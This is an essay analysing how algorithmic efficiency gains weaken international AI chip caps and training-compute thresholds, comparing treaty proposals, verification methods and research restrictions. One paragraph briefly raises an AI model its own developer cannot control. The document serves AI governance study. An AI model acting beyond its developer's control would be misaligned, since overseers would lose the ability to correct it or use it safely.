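A holdings cap also doesn't limit how long a run may last. Starting today with existing methods, the large holder could train the model in about five and a half months, while the small holder would need nine years. At g = 3, the small holder's best plan is to wait about two years for better methods and then train for eleven months. It would finish after three years, only six months sooner than with a 90-day run.

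These figures assume that each holder puts every chip into one run. A company that needs 90% of its chips for customers and research has a tenth of the compute for training, which adds 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. A government with a secret military programme might not reserve chips for those other uses, so the delay would be shortest for the actors that treaty members worry about most.

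### Thresholds that have to keep falling

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines a stricter regime than a holdings cap. Governments would forbid training runs above a FLOP threshold, move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Efficiency gains weaken this regime by letting developers train a dangerous model below the threshold, so governments have to lower it. Later, a cluster too small to be monitored is enough to train the model.

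A threshold meant to block the capability in the example would start just below 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the requirement fell threefold a year, the threshold would have to fall below 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP within six years, and it would then forbid a run the size of V4-Pro's pre-training. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in three weeks. By then the rule would cover ordinary university research, and inspectors would have to find very small groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* likewise argues that inspectors must monitor more compute over time or a large amount from the start, and that AI systems that automate research could shorten the time available.

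A single consumer GPU would be even harder to police. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker for AI than its data-centre chips. If a gaming card were as fast as an H100, it could train the model in the example after about 13 years at g = 3 or six years at g = 10. Extending the trend that far is very uncertain, but a treaty meant to last for decades would have to plan for the possibility.

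Barnett thinks governments probably won't see the point of no return coming, since nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do or how many untracked chips are too many. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a published method.

He also argues that governments can restrain training much more easily than use. A developer that has trained a dangerous model can't prove to other states that it has deleted every copy. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves many copies on different chips. If someone publishes or steals the parameters, the delays in the table no longer apply, because a holder with few chips can skip training.

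Adapting such a model also takes little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* puts fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of examples, at typically less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Even 1% of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take the holder of 50,000 chips about a month.

### What chips still limit once training is cheap

An actor that has a model still needs chips to run it. If, for simplicity, one chip runs one copy, an actor with a million chips can run a million copies and one with 50,000 chips can run 50,000. Sastry and colleagues expect wider deployment, which takes more compute, to have more impact, both good and bad. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, which proved too early. It argued that the United States would keep an advantage anyway because it has far more chips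 to run its models on.

DeepSeek ran into this limit with V4. At the release, it warned that the model would have throughput problems until Huawei's new chips shipped in volume in the second half of 2026, the South China Morning Post reported. It charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for the smaller V4-Flash, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. So DeepSeek had enough chips to train the model but not enough to serve everyone who might want it. A month later it made a 75% price cut permanent, which may mean the shortage had eased. But DeepSeek didn't confirm whether a better supply of Huawei chips had made the cut possible, Digital Pakistan reported, and companies also cut prices to win customers.

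More efficient inference also loosens this limit. Epoch AI found that the price of a token from a model of a given performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least threefold a year. Some of that drop came from cheaper chips and perhaps thinner profit margins, which don't help a holder whose total computing power is capped. But if better methods alone cut the computing power needed to run a given model to a third each year, a fixed stock of chips could run three times as many copies of it each year. At that rate, when the small holder crossed the threshold 2.7 years after the large one, it could run as many copies as the large holder could at its own crossing. By then the large holder could run 20 times as many.

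A cap on chips limits the scale at which AI can be used for longer than it limits access, though efficiency gains loosen both limits over time. The limit on scale matters most for activities that need many copies of a model, such as automating a large part of an economy or a research programme. Efficiency gains have probably not caught up with demand. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so companies are finding uses for every chip they have.

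Chips also limit how long each copy can reason. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for trading one kind of compute for the other:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Earlier research put the weight on inference between 0.5 and 1. In the example, the small holder's best model today falls short of the compute the capability needs by a factor of 37, or 1.56 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). By this rule, with a weight of 0.7, the holder could make up the difference immediately by using about 170 times as much inference compute on each task, because 1.56 / 0.7 is about 2.23 and 10^2.23 is about 170. The factor is 37 with a weight of 1 and about 1,300 with a weight of 0.5.

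On this estimate, the small holder doesn't have to wait 3.3 years. But each task now uses 170 chips, so its 50,000 chips can run only about 290 copies at that level. The cap keeps it from using the capability widely, though it can still use it for a few tasks it cares about, which would be enough for many kinds of misuse.

Ord acknowledges that many techniques for using more inference reach a plateau, beyond which extra compute adds nothing. Longer reasoning helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. It helps much less where the model lacks knowledge, which is how DeepSeek explained V3.2's weakness. But OpenAI showed its o3 model benefiting from 10,000 times as much compute as its small model o1-mini on a set of abstract puzzles. Ord was also writing when reports suggested that larger pre-training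 runs were no longer worthwhile, and developers have since continued to scale them.

The extra compute used for reasoning is a serious problem for training-compute thresholds because it never appears in the training total. *Beyond Training (2026)* adds that rules on inference would have the problem too. A monitor that identifies dangerous use by how much compute it takes will miss that use once better methods reduce the amount. A holdings cap does better because it counts a chip whether its owner uses it for training or for reasoning.

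Abilities that at first require a data centre seem to become available on much smaller hardware quite soon. Epoch AI found in 2025 that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run open models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier on several tests. Developers often tune small models to well-known tests, so the lag in practical use may be longer. Ord argues that published or stolen parameters would be worth less to anyone without many chips if dangerous abilities depended on heavy inference, but the evidence on small models suggests that they do not.

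Distillation helps to explain how this happens, and it links inference to reinforcement learning. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero began with a network that suggested moves. The program improved on these suggestions by searching through many possible continuations, calling the network thousands of times, and played 25,000 games against itself in this way. DeepMind then trained the network to predict these stronger moves without the search, and the cycle started again. Ord thinks language models could improve in a similar way, with long reasoning in place of the search. If this worked, a developer would use a lot of inference during training and get a model that needs less of it afterwards.

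Reinforcement learning uses chips, so a cap would slow it, but by how much is hard to judge because few developers publish how much compute they use for it. A stock of 50,000 chips could have done R1's training in about three hours, but DeepSeek has since put a much larger share of its compute into post-training. Even a post-training phase as large as pre-training would only double the compute for the whole model, a setback of about seven and a half months at g = 3. A cap would be more restrictive if each modest gain required ten times as much reinforcement learning.

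A developer with a frozen stock of chips must divide it between testing new methods, training the next model and serving customers, and a large holder can do much more of all three. If fewer experiments meant slower gains, g would fall and every delay in the table would lengthen. Past innovations suggest that this effect would be modest for small discoveries, but it could be larger for methods whose value only becomes clear at scale.

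Chips therefore still matter after training for anyone who wants to use AI on a large scale, but they hardly matter for someone who needs one copy of a model for one purpose.

### Governing a moving frontier

Aarne and Petrie propose fitting AI chips with tamper-resistant processors that let states check how others use the chips. They accept that efficiency gains will undermine any fixed limit on capability, but they don't think this defeats governance through chips. They argue that the advances that reduce the compute needed for a given capability also improve the largest models, so the actors with the most compute stay ahead. Those actors can use their better models to build countermeasures, which makes older capabilities less dangerous. An agreement would then only need to govern the "ever-moving frontier".

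Pilz and colleagues reach a similar position from their model of the access and performance effects. They argue that large developers develop a dangerous capability first and so have a "critical period" to warn governments and prepare defences before others can reproduce it. A developer might use its best model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even near a performance ceiling, where models are about equally good, a large developer can run more copies in defence.

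The critical period has to last at least as long as the defence takes to build, so a defence that takes D years requires a stock ratio of at least g^D. A two-year defence requires a ratio of 9 at g = 3 and 100 at g = 10, and a five-year defence requires 243 and 100,000. With a ratio of 20, the leader has 2.7 years at g = 3 and 1.3 years at g = 10.

Actual head starts have been shorter. Epoch AI measured average lags of four months for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and seven months for Chinese developers. Four months may be enough to patch a few widely used programs, but probably not to replace old software in hospitals and power stations. A treaty could lengthen the head start only if it also dealt with the publication of model parameters, because no ratio between chip stocks protects a lead that the leader's competitors erase by publishing their models.

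Acting first on defence also requires someone to build the defences. Pilz and colleagues note that large developers may not do so unless governments pay, and that some defences need permission to enter sensitive networks or read private messages. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* suggests tools that quickly patch critical infrastructure and systems that spot a new pandemic early by sequencing genetic material in wastewater, but these would protect people only once installed.

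On this reply, the incumbents' lead is a safety benefit, so a treaty that grandfathers existing stocks should preserve a large stock ratio. A common ceiling that brought latecomers level would remove that lead. Under such a treaty, a latecomer state would have to trust its rivals to use their lead to protect everyone and to share the defences they built. A ban on all large training runs would also undercut the reply, because it would stop the leaders from building the better models that the defence is supposed to rely on.

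### Capabilities that favour attackers

Being ahead helps less where attack is much easier than defence. *Small models, big threats (2026)* gives the example of biological weapons. Even if public institutions had far more compute, designing and releasing a pathogen with AI might be much easier than developing a vaccine and getting it to a whole population. Manufacturing, trials and distribution take time that a better model can't remove. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

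Some of the relevant models never needed much compute. Pilz and colleagues cite about 10²⁰ FLOP for training AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Eight H100s running at 35% of their rated speed could do that much computation in about ten hours. No plausible holdings cap would prevent a run of that size, so a cap can only affect dangers from large general-purpose models.

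For several dangers of that kind, the harm depends mainly on whether a model is good enough. Fogelson and colleagues cite reliably reproducing a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Once an attacker's model can do one of these things, it matters little that the incumbent has a much better model. With g = 3, the holder of 50,000 chips in the example reaches that level in 3.3 years, regardless of the other holder's 20-fold advantage.

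Other dangers have no such cut-off. Better models or more chips let someone attack more targets at once, attack faster and adapt better to an active defender, so a cap on chips keeps limiting the attacker after the threshold. Hacking belongs partly in both groups. Stealing one database may take only one copy of a model, while a campaign against thousands of companies takes many, and the defenders can run copies too. Fogelson and colleagues caution that attack and defence may depend on different skills, so a model that is better at finding flaws won't necessarily be better at repairing them.

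Aarne and Petrie concede that small amounts of compute might turn out to threaten international security. Even then, they would leave consumer GPUs outside the system, because states couldn't recall the cards already sold. They would rely instead on intelligence agencies and police equipped with AI tools. They expect malicious actors to lack the parameters of powerful models if legitimate developers protect them well. That is a strong assumption while leading companies publish the parameters of models only months behind the frontier.

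Other defences do not depend on having the better model. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone with the right instructions still can't get the materials. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI (2024)* calls these steps avoidance, because they prevent dangerous use of a capability that has already spread. It argues that society will need more of them as smaller and smaller actors become able to train advanced systems. A few years of delay from a cap would be most useful if governments used them for this kind of work.

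A model that its own developer can't control poses a harder problem, since the developer couldn't safely use it for defence. The large holder might recognise the danger and decide not to train the model, but the compute needed would keep falling for everyone else. Pilz and colleagues expect a voluntary pause among leading developers to work only while few others can train such a model. In the example, at g = 3, the million-chip holder would be the only one able to train it for about 2.7 years. After that, safety would depend on the holder of 50,000 chips making the same choice, and later on people with far fewer chips.

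## How treaty rules could respond to efficiency gains

A chip cap holds back a dangerous capability only until better methods make up for the missing chips, so the cap weakens every year if a treaty leaves algorithm research free. Governments could lengthen the delay by restricting that research, but latecomers would then lose a way of gaining on incumbents, and the ranking that grandfathering set up would become harder to change.

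Suppose an incumbent has 20 times as many chips as a latecomer. If research is unrestricted and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the latecomer reaches the incumbent's starting level in 2.7 years, although the incumbent will also have advanced by then. If restrictions slowed the gains to 1.2-fold a year, this would take about 16 years. If they stopped all progress, the latecomer would never reach that level. Restrictions would also preserve any lead the incumbent had in methods, because the latecomer could no longer look for better ones.

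### Rules on chip stocks

SALT I, a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of strategic missile launchers, and a treaty could freeze chip stocks in a similar way. None of the proposals discussed here does this, but the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, would create the records a freeze needs. It would require parties to register their chip clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days.

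Since a freeze favors early buyers, states may stockpile chips if they see restrictions coming, as Barnett expects. A party could also declare chips it doesn't have, to leave itself room to buy more later, so inspectors would have to check for overstated holdings as well as hidden chips.

Rules can be compared by how long they delay a capability that needs ten times as much compute as the largest holder can put into one training run today. Under a freeze, the largest holder reaches it after 2.1 years if methods become three times as efficient each year, or after one year if they become ten times as efficient.

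A common ceiling that lets holders keep and replace old stock lasts just as long, because the largest stock stays the same. The nearest existing proposal is a limit on chip production. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's governing council restrict the world's yearly output to what is needed for replacing old chips and a "modest expansion" of approved uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds production caps in only two. Under a production cap, if manufacturers sell to the highest bidder, most new chips will go to rich incumbents, so a treaty meant to help latecomers would have to reserve some for them.

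Parties could also retire old chips. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. In the earlier example of a common ceiling of 40 units, an incumbent with 100 units that could not replace worn-out chips would reach the ceiling in three years if a fifth of its original stock wore out each year.

Retiring chips does much less to limit capability. The largest holder would reach the tenfold capability after 2.9 years instead of 2.1, because losing 60% of its chips offsets only about ten months of threefold annual gains. To offset the gains completely, the ceiling would have to fall by two-thirds every year, which would shrink a stock of a million chips to about 4,100 in five years. Few governments would accept that, since the same chips run AI services people already use.

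Scher and colleagues considered a more drastic version, in which parties destroy their AI chips and shut down production. A state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, which would give others time to intervene. They concluded that inspectors could track chips well enough to make this unnecessary, and that the chips were too useful to give up.

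A pool that gave latecomers a share of the computing time on existing chips would narrow their gap with the leaders while keeping those chips in use and adding none. It would weaken the cap only if members combined their shares for a larger training run than any of them could do alone. The MIRI draft would move small clusters into shared, monitored data centres, but the owners would keep the right to use their own chips remotely.

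### Thresholds on training runs

The MIRI draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission, but developers planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit their code and data, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and use only methods on an approved list.

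Any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. This limit is partly meant to leave hobbyists alone, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the threshold for a ban. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore do a run that needs approval, but a forbidden run would be impractical.

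These rules treat holders of large and small chip stocks more equally than a freeze does. At the same speed, 1,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, so an incumbent with far more chips could not train a much better model. But the draft lets owners keep using existing models, and by its count, developers had trained 50 to 100 with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A latecomer could not train an equivalent. It could use existing models with open weights, but the draft gives parties no access to others' closed models without the owner's consent.

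Four of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten set numerical thresholds. They are the MIRI draft and three papers from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts limits on computing speed into numbers of H100 chips. Its last column shows when a training run just below the ban threshold could match OpenAI's GPT-5 if research remained unrestricted, based on Epoch AI's uncertain estimate that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

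| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Cluster banned above (H100s) | Cluster licensed or monitored above (H100s) | Years until a permitted run matches GPT-5, at 3× and 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | None | 16 | 3.8 and 1.8 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None | None | 1.7 and 0.8 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 100 | Already possible |
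| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 100,000 | 1,000 | Already possible |

The strictest and loosest training bans differ by a factor of 1,000, equivalent to a little over six years of threefold annual efficiency gains or three years of tenfold annual gains. Miotti's limit on clusters partly makes up for the gaps in the training ban. Running at full speed, the largest cluster Miotti allows would take about three years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, while the largest Aguirre allows would take less than four months.

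Scher and colleagues say they set the threshold for their ban low to leave room for algorithmic progress. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, makes a similar case for using compute as a stand-in for capability. A developer can't easily evade a compute threshold, because cutting compute generally makes the model less capable. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as natural progress, not evasion.

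### Thresholds that fall

Several proposals would lower their thresholds as methods improve. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), all parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit above which training is banned. According to the text, dangerous systems will need less compute over time because of better algorithms and discoveries such as new prompting methods. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI body, would also lower the threshold over time while investing in safety research.

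Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The technical body would also test models trained with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces.

As efficiency improves, a fixed threshold permits more effective compute the longer parties wait to review it. If efficiency triples every year, a threshold reviewed annually permits three times as much effective compute just before a review as just after the last one, and a threshold reviewed every three years permits 27 times as much. To stay below the danger level throughout, parties would have to set the threshold lower by the same factor at the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers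 can use a better training method in their next run and a better way of running models immediately.

A threshold that falls exactly as fast as algorithmic efficiency rises is quite fair to latecomers. The capability of the best model anyone may train stays constant, and reaching it takes fewer chips every year, so holders of small stocks can reach the same level as everyone else.

Scher and colleagues point out that the minimum cluster size that inspectors monitor would have to fall at the same rate as algorithmic efficiency rises. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years if efficiency tripled each year, or in about 14 months if it rose tenfold each year. The treaty would then have to cover chips in ordinary offices and homes, which the drafters consider undesirable even if it were feasible.

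Sara Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Regular reviews would partly answer this objection, but reviewers would still have to guess how much compute is dangerous. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could also veto a lower threshold.

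### Limits on algorithm research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research because they expect that lowering thresholds will eventually fail. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress, and cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of average progress. If progress stayed at threefold a year, a treaty body would have years of warning, but it might have none before an invention of that kind. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

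The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with methods for spreading training over many small sites. It also restricts work on better AI chips and ways of making them. A division of the technical body would decide which restricted research is banned and which is allowed under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

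Latecomers would lose a great deal under these restrictions. DeepSeek's work on V3 would probably have been covered, since much of it aimed to train a general-purpose model with less compute. The limits on chip research would also make it harder for a country with a weaker chip industry to catch up if the technical body counted copying a rival's existing process as an advance. Countries would need approval from both the United States and China to import chip-making equipment.

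Barnett thinks governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would need some research restrictions. His catalogue of past innovations suggests that a cap on chips would not have the same effect.

Nobody knows how much a ban would slow progress. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making such research a crime would reduce research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but he calls the figure speculative and dependent on credible enforcement. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, because researchers now duplicate some of each other's work and would presumably drop the least promising ideas first. If progress slowed to a third of its former pace, the tenfold capability would stay out of reach for 6.3 years instead of 2.1.

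### What inspectors could verify

Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check or support compliance with research restrictions. Organisations that declare themselves, such as today's leading AI companies, are the easiest to check. Inspectors could work there full time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Software could scan a company's code for signs of banned research and pass on only what inspectors need to see, which would protect trade secrets. Companies already scan customers' use of their models for misuse, and could also scan for AI research. It would be difficult to prove to foreign inspectors that these checks cover everything.

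Inspectors could also review the code of every large training run on monitored chips. If a secret group found a better method using a few dozen chips, it would want to apply that method on a large cluster, where inspectors would see that the method was new. Such a review can't prevent the discovery, but it can keep the method from being used on the largest known stocks of chips.

Small experiments are much harder to find. Scher knows of no way to reliably detect every cluster of eight H100s in the world. Better training data may also be hard to recognise, and tests of finished models can only suggest that something needs investigating. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts, so interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers would reveal less.

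Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data centre with about 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that is conspicuous in satellite images. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. A program for finding data centres in satellite images recognised every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s use, and missed all four smaller ones. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if it were deliberately concealed.

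Satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000 H100s, which could do a forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP run in 12 days. The MIRI draft would therefore combine satellite images with sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, though its drafters accept that clusters of fewer than 100 H100s may be quite difficult to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect new chips to be easier to control, because a few companies make the key parts. If inspectors tracked every new chip, secret projects would have to rely on old ones, which wear out. But efficiency gains would more than make up for the lost chips. If a secret stock lost a fifth of its chips every year while methods improved threefold a year, its effective compute would still grow 2.4-fold a year.

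### Scientific freedom and enforcement

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". Their draft would forbid states to fund, teach or publish banned research, and would let inspectors interview researchers and monitor where they are employed. American law already treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but later dropped the case.

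Scher warns that governments could misuse the checks for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Honest officials could also draw the boundaries badly, because it is hard to predict where research will lead. A method for training models with less compute is useful for ordinary purposes too, and developers with few chips need it most. The drafters reply that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence could concentrate power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people, which they consider a greater danger to freedom.

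Enforcement depends partly on how many people inspectors must watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Tracking a large share of the company staff seems feasible. But Barnett notes that researchers could move to states that refuse to cooperate, and that a government could run a secret programme inside military sites closed to inspectors.

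A ban on algorithmic research that most people obey makes cheating more valuable, because a secret programme would keep its discoveries to itself while its rivals' methods did not improve. A latecomer would have a strong reason to cheat, since only methods its rivals lack can narrow the gap. But an incumbent could hide more chips and run more experiments, so latecomers could not assume that cheating would favour them.

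### Access in exchange for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers states without nuclear weapons a share in the technology's peaceful benefits. An AI treaty could similarly give latecomers access to the incumbents' models in return for accepting limits on chips or research. This would not weaken the cap if latecomers used the models only on monitored chips, and it would address the gap most users would notice.

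Sharing methods would help latecomers more, but it would weaken the cap. Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. If that still held and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, learning the incumbents' methods would bring Chinese developers to any given capability about 15 months sooner. Incumbents might accept that for ordinary capabilities, but not if the cap was meant to keep a dangerous one from spreading.

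Barnett recommends limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which keeps chips in a few large data centres that governments can track. But the countries that host those data centres could later restrict access, so a latecomer that gave up buying chips in return for cloud access would need a treaty that made that access hard to cut off.

None of the proposals here fully addresses fairness to latecomers, though the MIRI draft goes furthest. It aims to preserve access to existing AI, presumes approval for chip sales between parties, and suggests pooling resources so that countries needn't run their own programmes. It also accepts that the United States would give up its technological lead. But the governing council would start with only the United States and China, which could amend the treaty without other members' consent. Other states would have to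 disclose the code of their larger training runs, and the technical body would have to share everything it received with those two governments. A state that left the treaty would have to give up or disable its larger clusters.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* lets every party take part in the yearly review, but its rules for revising the threshold don't cover the distribution of chips or models. The threshold rule in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* doesn't distinguish between early and late buyers. Barnett's plan offers small buyers cloud access but keeps chip-making equipment away from countries unlikely to accept future inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether inspectors could enforce the rules, and Scher's paper on verification doesn't discuss latecomers.

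### The options compared

The last column is for a capability that would now take ten times the compute of the largest holder's current training run. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year unless the rule itself slows the gains. If efficiency instead rose tenfold each year, the figures in the first two rows would fall to one year and the third to 1.1 years.

| Option | Nearest proposal or precedent | Effect on latecomers | How long it limits capability |
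|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at declared stocks | SALT I, for missile launchers | Permanently fixes the stock ratio | 2.1 years |
| Common ceiling, old stock kept and replaced | Production limits in the MIRI draft | Can buy up to the ceiling, if they can afford it | 2.1 years |
| Old stock retired down to a ceiling of 40% | Washington Naval Treaty, for warships | Can draw level in about three years | 2.9 years |
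| Old stock pooled | Suggested in the MIRI draft's staged plan | Gain computing time without buying chips | 2.1 years, or less if members combine their shares |
| Thresholds that fall with efficiency | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, the MIRI draft | Can train the best permitted model with fewer chips each year | As long as inspectors can find small clusters, about 2.5 years if monitoring starts at 16 H100s |
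| Limits on algorithm research | The MIRI draft, Barnett | Lose the chance to find better methods | 6.3 years if progress slows to a third of its pace, less if secret research succeeds |
| Access to models or methods | Non-Proliferation Treaty, cloud access in Barnett's plan | Can use better models, but depend on incumbents | No change if they only use models; shared methods bring latecomers to a capability sooner |
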